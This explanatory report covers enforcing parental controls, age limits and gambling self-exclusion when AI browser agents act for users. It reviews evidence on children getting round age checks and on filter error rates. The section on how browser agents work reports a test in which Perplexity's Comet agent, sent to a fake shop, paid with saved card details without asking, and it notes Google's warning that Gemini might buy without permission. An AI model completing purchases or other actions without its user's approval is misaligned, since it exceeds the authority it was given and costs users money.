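# Enforcing user-specific restrictions when AI agents act on the open web

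## What is a user-specific restriction, and what does an agent change?

A user-specific restriction is a limit on what a particular person may see, do or buy online. A parent sets one by blocking a website on a child's phone, a legislature by setting a minimum age for social media, and a gambler by asking betting companies to turn him away. These limits depend on who the user is, so the same page can be open to one member of a household and closed to another. Most controls rely on the restricted person being the one who uses the website, which until recently was nearly always true. It is less reliable now that AI systems browse and shop for their users, because a person can read a website or buy from it without opening it.

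Most restrictions can be described by who set the limit, whom it binds, what it forbids, and where it is enforced. The party that sets the limit is the *rule-setter*, and the person it binds is the *restricted user*. Enforcement can happen on the home network, on a device, in a browser, in an account, at the website, or at the point of payment.

| Restriction | Who sets it | Whom it binds | What it forbids | Where enforcement happens |
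|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parental control | A parent | A child | Chosen sites, apps, contacts or hours | Router, device, browser, account or app |
| Legal age limit | A legislature | Everyone under the age | Gambling, pornography, social media accounts | Usually the website or app, sometimes the device |
| School or work filter | A school or employer | Pupils or staff | Sites on a blocklist, or all sites off an approved list | The organisation's network, devices and accounts |
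| Spending cap | A parent, or the user | A child, or the user | Purchases above a set sum | Account, app or payment |
| Gambling self-exclusion | The gambler | The same gambler | Use of gambling accounts | The gambling website |

Parental controls are the most varied of these. eSafety's *Parental controls*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, describes tools that block sites, filter whole categories of content, limit who can contact a child and cut off access after a set time. Rules on a home router cover every laptop, console and smart TV that joins the wi-fi, but they often give less detailed control than software on each device. Each control also works only where it is enforced. Family Link, Google's parental-control service, lets a parent block particular sites in the Chrome browser, or allow only approved ones, whenever the child is signed in. Google warns that on a Windows,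 Mac or Linux computer, the child can sign out, open a guest window or switch to another browser, and the Chrome settings then no longer apply.

Companies usually have the duty to enforce legal age limits. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and other platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. The European Commission proposed a minimum age for social media in September 2026 as part of its EU KIDS Act, though Galissaire (2026) notes in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* that the act treats AI chatbots differently. To apply an age limit, a service needs *age assurance*, which is any method of establishing a user's age. In *Age Assurance Online*, Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper (2026) distinguish two roles: an evaluator, which decides whether the user is in the permitted age range, and an enforcer, which allows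 or blocks access based on that decision. Websites typically send visitors to an outside company that checks an identity document or a selfie and returns a yes or a no. The user's device can also perform either role. Some age rules require gentler default settings for minors, such as no notifications at night, instead of blocking access.

Employers and schools mostly filter the web through networks and accounts they manage, and some agent products now include similar controls. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes lists that let a company's administrators limit the agent to approved sites or block it from others. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page described a similar blocklist for business and education customers, though OpenAI has since replaced that product with ChatGPT Work. These lists restrict only the agent, so an employee could still open a blocked site by hand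 unless the company's ordinary filter also blocked it.

Spending caps tend to apply to only one service. California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, lists limits on what a child can spend inside a game or app among app-level controls. Payment companies are also building caps for agents. A speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) describes a Visa system intended to let approved agents find and buy things within a user's spending limits.

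Self-exclusion differs from other restrictions because the person sets the limit on himself and wants it to hold after he changes his mind. Gamstop is the self-exclusion scheme for online gambling in Great Britain. A person registers with a name, date of birth, home address, email addresses and phone numbers, and chooses a minimum period of six months, one year or five years. Nobody can cancel during that period. Afterwards the exclusion continues for up to seven more years, unless the person asks for its removal and waits through a cooling-off period of at least 24 hours. When anyone tries to use an online gambling account, the operator checks with Gamstop and refuses people on the register. Gamstop says over half a million people are registered. The scheme covers only operators with a British licence. It also depends on matching the details a person gave, and the Gambling Commission's *Self-exclusion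 with GAMSTOP* (2021) reports that minor changes to those details can let an excluded person gamble.

### How a browser agent works

A *browser agent* is an AI system that carries out a task by opening pages, clicking, typing and submitting forms. The company that runs it and holds the user's account is the *agent provider*. Auto browse, a feature of Google's Gemini assistant in Chrome, follows a fairly typical sequence. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user types a request, such as booking a restaurant table, and Gemini responds with a plan, which the user reviews before clicking a button to start. The user need not name any sites, because Gemini chooses them.

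The agent then has to read each page. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), which draws on a year of running a commercial agent, describes two main methods. One gives the model a screenshot, and the model picks the spot to click. The other uses the accessibility tree, a simplified outline of the page that browsers already build for screen readers. For example, a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" takes up more than 100 lines of web code but only a few lines of the tree. The tree numbers the text box 39, and the model fills it in by issuing a command to type text into item 39. Many agents combine the two methods. Either way, a pop-up asking visitors to confirm that they are over 18 reaches the model as some text and a button, much as a cookie notice does.

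The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out the click or keystroke. The page changes, the agent reads it again, and the model picks the next action. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes this loop as running until the agent completes the task, can make no more progress or decides to stop.

The loop pauses for a human before some actions. Auto browse is meant to get the user's confirmation before it submits a form or sends a message, and it may hand the task back for the user to finalise a payment or create an account. 9to5Google (2026) reported in January that the user had to press the buy button personally. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent in ChatGPT's remote browser asks for confirmation in the chat before a booking or payment, and can go ahead once the user confirms. Anthropic prohibits its Chrome agent from making purchases, although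 users can switch off the approval prompts for many other actions. The agent reports the result in the chat when the loop ends.

All of that is the companies' own account of how their products should behave. Google warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) cites a test in which researchers asked Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and paid without asking. This is evidence about how an agent acts, but not about how one acts for a restricted user. Restricted users raise a further problem even when confirmation works perfectly, because the request goes to whoever gave the task. If a child asked for the purchase, the child approves it, and no step involves a parent.

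Where the browser runs also matters. A *local browser* runs on the user's device and uses its internet connection and, with auto browse, the user's existing sign-ins. A *remote browser* runs on the agent provider's servers. OpenAI's remote browser keeps working after the user has closed the computer, and uses none of the cookies, extensions or sign-ins stored on it.

### What the agent separates

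Few controls identify the person at the keyboard. A router filter applies to whoever is on the wi-fi, Family Link to whoever is signed in to the child's account, and Gamstop's check to whoever gives a registered person's details. Using a connection, an account or personal details as a stand-in for the person works tolerably well while the person, the browser and the connection are all in the same place. Iqbal makes a similar point about web security, where safeguards such as asking before a site may use the camera rest on the assumption that the user performs each action and sees each page. Iqbal is concerned with agents that follow malicious instructions, but parental controls rest on much the same assumption.

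With an agent, the person, the software that acts and the internet connection can each be in a different place. The person may be at home on a phone while the model runs in a data centre, even when the clicks happen on the user's own device, as 9to5Google describes for auto browse. The agent may reach the website over the family's wi-fi or from the provider's servers, and this can change during a task. Gemini Spark, another of Google's agents, can work through the user's own Chrome, but Google notes that it might move to a remote browser if the user turns the device off mid-task. A router filter that applied at the start of the task may therefore not apply to the rest of it.

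OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes an intermediate arrangement, a browser that runs on the user's own computer but keeps its cookies and sign-ins separate from the user's Chrome profile. The home router still carries its traffic, but a filter that exists only in the child's Chrome profile does not apply in this browser.

*Circumvention* means getting round a restriction that is in force, as when a child signs out of a filtered account. But when an agent carries out a task in a remote browser, its traffic may never pass through the home filter, and the child may not know that the filter would have applied. The outcome is the same for the parents, but a stronger router password would not prevent it. Other controls depend less on who operates the browser. For example, a gambling site that checks an account holder's details with Gamstop should get the same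 result whether a person or an agent entered them.

### Two invented cases

Maya and Daniel are invented, but their situations are fairly ordinary. Maya is 14. Her parents block gambling and alcohol sites, cap her spending at £30 a week and stop her from using an agent after 21:00. They are the rule-setters for all of these limits, but the state also has its own rule about gambling. The Gambling Commission's *Protection of children and other vulnerable persons*, part of the licence conditions for British operators, requires betting shops, for instance, to have procedures that prevent underage gambling. That duty would remain even if Maya's parents relaxed their block.

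Parents may not know how much their children use AI. Galissaire reports a YouGov survey in which 40% of French 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while parents' estimates put the figure at 26%. The survey covered generative AI, including chatbots, and the share of children using browser agents is presumably much smaller.

Daniel, an adult, has excluded himself from gambling through Gamstop. Nobody supervises him, and he has his own agent account and bank card. When he registered with Gamstop, he agreed not to log in to gambling accounts, open new ones or otherwise try to get round the scheme. His restriction has to hold even if he later tells the agent to break it, which is awkward for a product designed to do what its user asks.

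### Browsing, buying and delegating

An agent can break a restriction even if it only reads web pages. Suppose Maya, whose parents have set a rule about gambling, asks for the best odds on Saturday's match. The agent opens several betting sites and puts the odds in the chat, along with a sign-up offer. Maya has not visited a gambling site or bought anything. The agent has broken the rule if it forbids gambling material, but it is less clear whether it has if the rule forbids only visits to the sites. Her parents probably never decided which they meant, because people used to have to visit a betting site to see what was on it.

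When an agent can buy things, enforcing a spending limit requires adding up purchases across shops. If Maya's agent spends £12 at each of three shops, every purchase is below £30 but the total is £36, so a limit inside any one shop's app would not catch it. Rules about categories of site can also fail, because a supermarket is not an alcohol site but an order from one can include a bottle of wine. A 21:00 curfew on using agents is ambiguous if Maya gives an instruction at 20:50 and goes to bed, and a remote browser finishes the order at 21:20. Whether she broke the curfew depends on whether "using an agent" means giving the instruction or having the work done.

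*Delegation* means giving another party, human or machine, authority to act for oneself. Any request to an agent is delegation of a sort, which is why the speech from the Australian Treasury describes shopping as moving "from browsing to delegation". The harder case is when the agent passes part of the job on. *Web$hell* (2026) describes a system called Agent-E, in which a planner assigns steps to a separate browser agent that works on the pages and reports back. An agent that receives part of a task like this is a *sub-agent*. For example, Daniel might tell his main agent about his self-exclusion, and later ask it to organise a Friday night in with friends for under £60. The planner tells a sub-agent to find and book some online entertainment within that budget, and the sub-agent comes back with places in a poker tournament. The sub-agent followed its instructions exactly, but the planner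 had left the self-exclusion out of them.

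## How often do children get round the controls, and how?

Estimates of how many children get round online restrictions range from about 5% to more than 70%. Much of that variation comes from whom each study asked and what it counted. The evidence in this section is about people, mostly children using ordinary apps and browsers, not chatbots or AI agents.

Age checks required by law need to be considered separately from parental controls, because parents have no power to waive them. A parent can unlock a blocked game if she chooses, but if she shows her own face to a pornography site's age check so that her son can get in, she is helping him get round a legal restriction. Researchers have studied the legal checks far more closely than parental controls.

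### Age checks in Britain

Since July 2025, the Online Safety Act has required services in Britain that allow pornography and some other harmful material to use "highly effective" age assurance. The regulator, Ofcom, accepts methods such as estimating age from a face, matching a photo ID or checking a credit card, but not a tick box or a typed-in date of birth. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counted more than 69 million completed checks on 32 services between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. This count does not show how many of the people who passed were children.

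Ofcom concludes, largely from its own surveys, that circumvention "appears low". Two other surveys, BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026) and Internet Matters' *The Online Safety Act* (2026), found much higher rates. The UK government commissioned the BMG survey and published it the day before Ofcom's report. Internet Matters is a non-profit that advises parents.

| Survey | Children and dates | What counted | Result |
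|---|---|---|---|
| BMG Research | 2,299 aged 11 to 17, May 2026 | Ever getting round any age check, including a tick box | 39% |
| Internet Matters | 1,270 aged 9 to 16, with their parents, September to October 2025 | Getting round age checks, including with a false birth date | 32% |
| Ofcom, media use survey | Aged 13 to 17, November 2025 to February 2026 | Getting round a stricter check, such as a face scan or photo ID, in the past 12 months | 5% |
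| Ofcom, VPN survey | Aged 11 to 17, March 2026 | Using a VPN in the past six months to reach content or features meant for older people | 5% |

A VPN, or virtual private network, sends a user's traffic through another computer, which can make the user appear to be in a different country.

The 39% and the 5% can both be right. BMG Research asked about any check a child had ever got round, while Ofcom's media use survey asked only about the stricter checks and only about the past year. The checks that children meet most often are the weakest. In BMG's survey, 57% had met a tick box and 56% a request for a date of birth, but only 45% had met any of the stricter kinds. Of the children who had got round a check, 60% had also met a stricter one, so at most about 23% of all children could have got round a stricter check. BMG concludes that most of the circumvention involved self-declaration, such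 as ticking a box or entering a date of birth.

The figures are also uncertain because they are self-reported. BMG Research first questioned parents, most of whom then handed the device to their child, and Internet Matters used a similar method. Children may admit to less when a parent is nearby, and Ofcom warns that its own 5% figures may be too low for the same reason. Some teenagers may also exaggerate, but none of the surveys can show how many.

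In the BMG survey, a further 14% of children had tried to get round a check but never managed it, roughly a quarter of all those who had tried. Of children aged 13 and over, 43% had succeeded, compared with 28% of 11- and 12-year-olds.

BMG Research found that 63% of the children who had got round a check did it by posing as someone old enough, usually with a false date of birth. Only 11% of these children had used a parent's or relative's ID, which is between 2% and 3% of all the children surveyed. The second most common method was changing their apparent location, used by 27% of those who had got round a check, or 10% of all the children surveyed.

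Internet Matters also found that giving a false birth date was the most common method (13%), followed by using someone else's login (9%). About a quarter of parents (26%) had let their child get round an age check. Of all parents, 17% had actively helped and 9% had allowed it or knowingly ignored it. These parents said they did so only when they thought the activity was safe.

The Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA), the trade body for companies that sell age checks, reads these results differently, though it has an interest in showing that the technology works. AVPA's *Response to Internet Matters report* argues that a false birth date is not a failure of age assurance, because a site that relies on typed-in birth dates has not checked anyone's age. It describes borrowing a login or a device (8% for devices) as "collusion", comparable to an adult buying alcohol for a minor. It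 also points out that the report's most eye-catching stories, such as children drawing on facial hair, came from focus groups of a few dozen people and have no percentage attached. That correction was needed, because Internet Matters' own summary for parents, *Are children safer online?* (2026), puts the drawn-on facial hair in the same sentence as the 32%.

The trade body is right about birth dates, and BMG's later and larger survey supports it. The trade body's argument about collusion is weaker, because some children use a parent's login without the parent knowing, and borrowed logins work partly because of how companies have designed the checks. Ofcom found that the number of checks peaked in August 2025 and then declined, probably because many services save the result of a user's first check to the account or device. Anyone who uses that account afterwards counts as an adult. AVPA itself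 recommends repeating the check from time to time, which would make borrowing harder.

### VPNs and sites without checks

VPNs have had more public attention than false birth dates, although far fewer children seem to use them to avoid age checks. AVPA, a trade body, and Ofcom disagree about what a 7% figure for VPN use means in Internet Matters' survey of 1,270 children. AVPA reads it as the share of all children surveyed who had used a VPN to get round a check, or about 89 children. Ofcom reads it as a share of only the children who had got round a check, or about 28. AVPA's reading fits better with the percentages for the other methods, which add up to roughly the 32% who had got round a check by any means.

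Ofcom estimates that 2.2 million people a day in Britain now use VPN apps, up from 1.2 million before the checks began. Its earlier estimate, based on data from a different supplier, showed use doubling and then falling back. Neither dataset can distinguish children from adults. BMG Research asked children who had used a VPN why they did so. The most common reason was privacy (30%), and 22% wanted to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games.

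A child can also avoid a check by going to a site that does not have one. In the BMG survey, 53% of children had deliberately chosen a site, app or game for this sort of reason, 37% because it had no check and 34% because its check looked easy. Moving from a checked site to an unchecked one does not count as circumvention here, because the second site never applied the restriction.

Tracking data show some children getting round the controls. Ofcom recorded the sites and apps that a panel of 8- to 14-year-olds opened on their phones, tablets and computers between October 2025 and March 2026. In a month, 8% of them opened a pornography site. Half of those children opened only sites with age checks, and 87% of all visits lasted less than 30 seconds, so many visits probably ended at the check. But the children also found 121 sites with pornography that anyone could view. One 14-year-old boy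 visited only PornHub in the first round of tracking, before it introduced checks, and 25 different sites in the second round.

Five children visited pornography sites in both rounds, and their visits to PornHub fell from 122 to eight. The sample is tiny, and the tracking software could not detect what was on the screen. But the tracking does not rely on children's own accounts, and it suggests that a check can turn a child away from one site without stopping them from looking for pornography elsewhere.

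Dating apps are a less encouraging case, because teenagers seem to have passed the checks that were in place. Ofcom cites audience data in which 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds who used the internet visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps in December 2025. The figure was the same in May, before the new duties began, though the December figure is based on only 118 teenagers. Visitors spent an average of between one and four hours on an app over the month, which suggests that they got past the age checks. Two of the four dating services that Ofcom examined had no liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. Ofcom reports that the services have since begun to improve their checks.

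### Australia's under-16 rule

Australia's rule binds the platforms and does not penalise children or parents. It covers only accounts, so children may still watch videos without logging in. For *Early days, early insights* (2026), the regulator, eSafety, surveyed the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, shortly before the rule began in December 2025 and again in March and April 2026. The share with an account on at least one of the ten restricted platforms fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share who had used one of the platforms in the previous four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%.

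Following individual children explains part of the gap. About 13% had an account before the rule and none three months later, but most of that group (10% of all the children) still used a restricted platform without an account of their own. Only the other 3% had stopped using the platforms altogether.

eSafety then asked the 357 children who still had an account why they had been able to keep it. They could give more than one reason. Recalculated as a share of all 803 children, the figures shrink by more than half.

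| Reason for still having an account | Of the 357 with accounts | Of all 803, roughly | Is it circumvention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform had not asked for proof of age | 50.2% | 22% | No, the child never met a check |
| The account gives an age of 16 or over | 37.1% | 16% | Unclear, as the false age may be older than the rule |
| The platform's check got the age wrong | 18.2% | 8% | Not if the child answered honestly |
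| Another trick, such as someone else's ID | 12.0% | 5% | Yes |
| A parent helped | 10.9% | 5% | Yes |
| The child opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% | 4% | Yes |
| The child used a VPN | 7.4% | 3% | Yes |

Half of the children with accounts had therefore kept at least one of them without having to do anything. The 42.1% includes these children as well as those who used a sibling's ID, so it is not a rate of circumvention. eSafety blames the platforms. That conclusion suits a regulator whose job is to make platforms comply, but children are well placed to know whether an app has asked their age. eSafety adds that workarounds may be uncommon because children have had so little need of them. If so, the use of VPNs and borrowed IDs could rise once platforms start checking properly.

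Parents reported a larger fall in account ownership than children did. eSafety's *Under the new age restrictions* (2026) reports an earlier survey of 898 parents, carried out in January and February. According to The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026), account ownership among under-16s fell from 49.7% to 31.3%, a relative fall of 37%. The children's own answers give a relative fall of about 20%.

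Some of the difference may come from sampling, and some from memory, because the parents answered only once and had to recall the period before the rule. Some parents also don't know that their children use social media. In eSafety's own before-and-after survey, the share of children who had recently used social media without their parents knowing rose from 23.3% of recent users to 33.3% after the rule began. The Star also reports more than five million restricted accounts, but one child can have several accounts and open new ones.

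The lowest estimate of compliance is about 27% among 14- and 15-year-olds. It comes from a survey of 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 in March and April 2026, reported in *Why Bans Fail* (2026), a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute (BFI). Among the 14- and 15-year-olds, 63.8% had used a restricted platform in the past week, compared with 87.1% of the older teenagers, to whom the rule does not apply.

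These results are closer to eSafety's than they look. The regulator's sample included 10- to 12-year-olds, many of whom had no account to begin with, while the Chicago survey concentrated on the ages at which social media matters most. Past-week use rose with age, from 57.1% among 14-year-olds to 68.3% among 15-year-olds. Past-week use can also overstate how many teenagers get round this law, because it includes those who watch YouTube without logging in, which the law allows.

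The survey is more useful on motives. Most of the 14- and 15-year-olds believed that their peers were still on the platforms, and most found the rule easy to get round. Those who had not complied mainly gave social reasons, such as friends who were still there and a fear of missing out. Those who had complied reported boredom and difficulty keeping up with friends. The teenagers also thought compliers were less popular than non-compliers.

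In a companion survey, the researchers asked teenagers what share of their peers would have to comply before they would do so themselves. The average answer was around three-quarters. The researchers used the spread of answers, and what teenagers believed their peers were doing, to calculate where compliance would settle. If 27% comply but fewer than 27% are willing to at that level, some will stop, which gives others a reason to stop too. According to BFI, compliance would settle at around 18% unless enforcement changed. That forecast relies on teenagers knowing how they would act in a situation they have never been in, so the exact figure deserves little weight. It is easier to believe that low compliance leads more teenagers to stop complying, because a teenager who gives up Snapchat misses out on more when everyone else has kept it.

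### How well the checks stand up to testing

Surveys measure what children have done, which depends partly on how hard they have tried. Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, of the Polytechnic University of Milan, tested the checks directly in *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026). They examined 154 popular adult sites from four countries that legally require age checks, though under different regimes. They found checks on 69 of the sites when visiting from the UK, 38 from France, seven from Germany and four from Italy.

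The British figure is lower than Ofcom's, which is 64 of the UK's 100 most popular pornography sites as of June 2026, with another ten blocking British visitors altogether. The Milan list pools sites popular in any of the four countries, so it includes some that British users may rarely visit.

Fifteen companies supplied the checks, and ten of them offered to estimate a visitor's age from a selfie. The researchers tested those ten with images and video that did not show a real adult in front of the camera, allowing up to three attempts at each test. All ten systems accepted at least one fake. Three accepted every type of fake by every route tested, while another failed in only one combination of type and route. The paper does not identify which company produced which result.

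This is hard to reconcile with the trade body's assurance that such tricks work only on substandard systems, unless such systems are common. Lavermicocca and colleagues tested the age checks that adult sites were using to meet a legal duty, not a random sample of all age checks. Some of the tests required time and technical skill, so the results show what is possible for researchers who have both, rather than how often a 14-year-old succeeds. In the BMG survey, only 6% of the children who had posed as someone older had used altered images or a disguise, which is between 1% and 2% of all children.

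The researchers argue that easily defeated checks are difficult to justify even if regulators only want to stop casual access, because millions of adults must hand over a face scan or an identity document in an embarrassing context. Lavermicocca and colleagues therefore want a proof of age that its owner cannot lend or sell. Their list of likely adversaries includes minors who borrow a parent's credentials and black-market sellers of accounts that have already passed a check. Better face recognition would not stop either group if anyone who can log in can still use the account.

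### Controls that parents set

The evidence on parental controls is thinner, and much of it comes from companies with a commercial interest. Uswitch's *Nearly half of parents unaware that kids can bypass parental controls* (2026) reports a June survey of UK parents of 11- to 18-year-olds. Uswitch, a price-comparison site, released the results along with a free tool for setting up parental controls. Among parents who had safety features in place, three in ten said their child had got round them. One in five said their child had watched them type in a passcode in order to learn it, but this figure does not show how many of those children then got in.

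A year earlier, the security company Norton got a much higher figure. It surveyed 1,000 UK adults, and 53% of the parents among them said their children had got round at least some of the rules they set at home, according to IT Brief UK's *UK kids bypass online controls, widening family digital divide* (2025). Norton's question seems to have been broader because it covered limits on screen time, so a child who kept playing for 20 minutes after being told to stop might count. The children's ages may also differ. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often a correctly installed filter fails.

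The respondents in both surveys were parents, who can report only what they have noticed. In the Uswitch survey, 46% of parents did not know, or did not believe, that hidden browsers and VPNs could get round the controls on their child's phone. Turner, in *Children Easily Bypassing Parental Controls, ICO Finds*, describes three studies by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, that indicate parents may have less oversight than they think. One was a survey of more than 4,000 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents.

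Parents sometimes help their children get round the controls. A VPN on a child's phone encrypts its traffic, so a filter on the home router usually cannot detect which sites the phone is visiting. BMG Research found that, among children who used a VPN, 43% had it paid for by a parent and 22% had a parent's help setting it up. Many of these parents presumably wanted to protect their child's privacy and did not realise that the VPN might bypass their own filter. Other parents may not know about the VPN. In 9% of households, rising to 15% among 16- and 17-year-olds, the child reported having used one but the parent did not mention any.

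Borrowing a device also gets round parental controls, and requires no technical knowledge. A control set only on a child's phone doesn't apply to a friend's phone or an old tablet. Good figures for this are hard to find. The 8% in the Internet Matters survey who had borrowed a device did so to get round age checks, and children may or may not do the same to get round parental controls.

Talking to children about their online activity might help. AVPA points out that in the Internet Matters survey, 37% of children who did not discuss it with their parents had got round restrictions, compared with 26% of those who did. This is only a correlation, and children who have something to hide may talk less.

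### Borrowed accounts, willing adults and friends

For enforcing a child's limits on an agent, children using an adult's account are a more pressing problem than children fooling a facial age check. Suppose Maya, who is 14, uses the family laptop to type a request into her father's agent. The agent provider sees an adult's account, perhaps one that has already passed an age check. If the agent works in a local browser, it may also have access to her father's signed-in accounts and saved cards. Maya hasn't had to bypass any technical control, and if nobody has told her not to use the account, she may not think she is getting round anything.

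Adults who help children get round the controls are harder to design for, because some of them are entitled to make exceptions. Maya's parents can let her spend £40 one week instead of £30, and an agent should be able to act on that, but they cannot give her permission to gamble. If a product gives parents no easy way to approve a single exception, they may lend her their own account instead, which removes every limit. The British parents who had let their children past an age check said they did so when they judged the activity to be safe, so many of them probably wanted to make an exception rather than abandon the rules.

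Friends influence both how teenagers get round controls and what they would ask an agent to do. In the BMG survey, half of the children who had got round an age check had learned how from friends of their own age, and 21% had worked it out alone. A request that gets an agent to ignore a limit could spread around a school in the same way. The Australian teenagers who stayed on restricted platforms did so largely because their friends were there. An agent that only fetched and summarised posts would therefore be of little use to a 14-year-old, compared with one that could hold an account and reply to her friends.

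## How much do filters wrongly block, and how much do they miss?

Every filter lets some forbidden pages through, so children do not always need a trick to get past one. Filters also block pages that no rule forbids, such as a news site assigned for homework. Researchers have measured both errors since about 2000, and the results depend heavily on the filter's setting and on which pages they test. The evidence comes from tests of filters, app stores and chatbots, and from surveys of their users, but none of it comes from browser agents acting for restricted users.

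### How filters work

The simplest filters use a list of addresses. Before a browser opens a site, it looks up the site's name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, and a filter there can refuse to answer for any name on its list. This method is quick, but it can only block or allow a whole site, and it covers only the sites someone has added. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) compared popular free blocklists with a week of real traffic. Those lists cover only security threats, so a parent who installed one would still have no filter for gambling or pornography.

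Most filters sold to schools block sites by category. The filter company sorts sites into categories such as games, news or pornography, and the customer chooses which to block. *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) Ruling*, a 2002 American court decision about filters in public libraries, divides the company's work into collecting pages ("harvesting") and assigning them to categories ("winnowing"). Customers cannot easily check the result, because filter companies treat the contents of each category as a trade secret, according to The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024), an investigation of American school filters.

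A keyword filter looks for particular words in the address or text of a page. It works on pages that nobody has categorised, but a filter that blocks the word "breast" to stop pornography can also block advice about cancer. A classifier, a statistical model trained on labelled examples, uses many features of a text or image to score how likely it is to be forbidden.

Language models can apply a rule written in ordinary words, such as "block shops that sell alcohol, but allow recipes that use wine". *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025) found that the models classified websites effectively with an acceptable amount of computing, and then used them to pick out adult sites from a list of popular ones. An earlier study had found adult sites partly by searching for words like "porn" and "sex" in their addresses, but that search misses any adult site whose address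 doesn't contain such words.

### The two error rates

Two rates describe a filter's mistakes:

- Underblocking rate = forbidden items let through ÷ all forbidden items
- Overblocking rate = allowed items blocked ÷ all allowed items

Neither the overblocking rate nor the underblocking rate is much use alone, because a filter can reach zero overblocking by blocking nothing, or zero underblocking by blocking the entire internet.

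Making a filter stricter usually means that it misses less but wrongly blocks more. Suppose a classifier scores pages from 0 to 100 and gives a sex-education page 70 and a pornographic page with little text 60. Blocking everything above 55 blocks both pages, while blocking only pages above 75 allows both. No cut-off blocks the pornographic page and allows the educational one, so the filter needs a classifier that scores the pornographic page higher.

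The proportion of forbidden pages also matters. If 300 of 10,000 pages are forbidden, a filter that misses 10% of the forbidden pages and blocks 4% of the rest will correctly block 270 pages and wrongly block 388.

| | Forbidden | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 270 | 388 | 658 |
| Let through | 30 | 9,312 | 9,342 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The filter makes the right decision on about 96% of pages, but 388 of its 658 blocks (59%) are wrong. Allowed pages are so much more common that 4% of them outnumber 90% of the forbidden ones. If *p* is the share of pages that are forbidden, *u* the underblocking rate and *o* the overblocking rate, then:

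Share of blocks that are wrong = *o*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*o*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *u*)*p*]

If 30% of the pages were forbidden instead of 3%, the same filter would be wrong in only about 9% of its blocks.

Campaigners and filter companies can therefore describe the same test very differently. Peacefire, a group that campaigned against filters, tested the SurfWatch filter on 1,000 .com sites in its *Study of Average Error Rates for Censorware Programs*. SurfWatch blocked 51 sites, 42 of them wrongly. Peacefire reported an error rate of 82%, which is the share of blocked sites that were harmless. It is also correct to say that SurfWatch blocked only about 4% of the harmless sites in the test.

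The National Coalition Against Censorship collected hundreds of absurd blocks from almost 100 tests and studies. These examples prove that overblocking happens, but they don't show how often it happens or how much filters miss. Estimating the overblocking rate also requires a count of the harmless pages that the filter allowed.

### Health sites at different settings

The best-known early test measured the effect of making a school's filter stricter. In *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, Richardson, Resnick and colleagues (2002) imitated teenagers' searches, running 24 on health and six for pornography. They sorted the results by hand into 2,467 health sites, 516 pornographic sites and 1,004 others, then tested seven filters, six of them common in schools and libraries, at two or three settings each.

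| Setting | Pornographic sites missed | Health sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 13% | 1.4% |
| Moderate | 10% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 9% | 24% |

At the strictest setting, filters blocked one more pornographic site in every hundred than at the moderate setting, and 19 more health sites in every hundred. The setting mattered more than the product. *See No Evil* (2002), a summary from KFF, the health foundation behind the study, concludes that filters can block pornography without interfering much with health research if the strictest settings are avoided.

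Filters blocked sexual health sites more often than average. Even at the loosest setting, they blocked about 10% of the health sites that came up in searches for terms such as "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay". At the moderate setting, they blocked 20% to 27%, depending on the term (PBS, 2002). At the strictest setting, they blocked about half of all sexual health sites, including a page on sexually transmitted diseases from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (The Advocate, 2002). Few institutions seem to have chosen the loosest setting. Only one had done so in a poll of 20 school districts and library systems with filters, described in California Healthline's *Internet Filters Often Block Sexual Health Information, Study Finds*.

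### Random pages and the COPA trial

A few years later, the statistician Philip Stark measured filters for the US Department of Justice, which was defending the Child Online Protection Act (COPA) in court. The 1998 law required commercial pornography sites to check visitors' ages. The government had to show that no less restrictive measure would work, and filters were the obvious alternative. Stark's *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering* describes how he drew random pages from the search indexes of Google and MSN in 2005 and 2006, and a team of reviewers categorised them. About 1.1% were adult entertainment.

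On the Google pages, AOL's Mature Teen setting missed 8.9% of adult pages and blocked 22.6% of clean ones, while Norton's default setting missed 60.2% and blocked 1.4%. A trade-off between the two errors doesn't fully explain the differences between filters, because some products did better on both. SafeEyes missed 16.2% and blocked 3.3%, while MSN's pornography setting missed slightly more (16.8%) and blocked about six times as many clean pages (19.6%).

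Stark also tested pages that people would find by searching. These are the results for AOL Mature Teen, the strictest filter:

| Source of pages | Share that were adult | Adult pages missed | Clean pages blocked | Clean pages blocked per adult page blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages in Google's index | 1.1% | 8.9% | 22.6% | 22 to 23 |
| Results of ordinary searches | 1.7% | 6.2% | 12.5% | 7.6 |
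| Results of the most popular searches | 14.1% | 1.3% | 19.6% | 1.1 |

The share of clean pages blocked hardly changes between the first row and the last, but the number of wrong blocks for each correct one falls from more than 20 to about one, mainly because adult pages make up a greater share of popular results. The filters also missed fewer of the adult pages that people were likely to find. Norton's default setting, for example, missed 60.2% of adult pages in Google's index but only 9.9% of those among the most popular results. This may be why Richardson and colleagues, whose pornography sample came from six searches, found less underblocking than Stark did on random pages.

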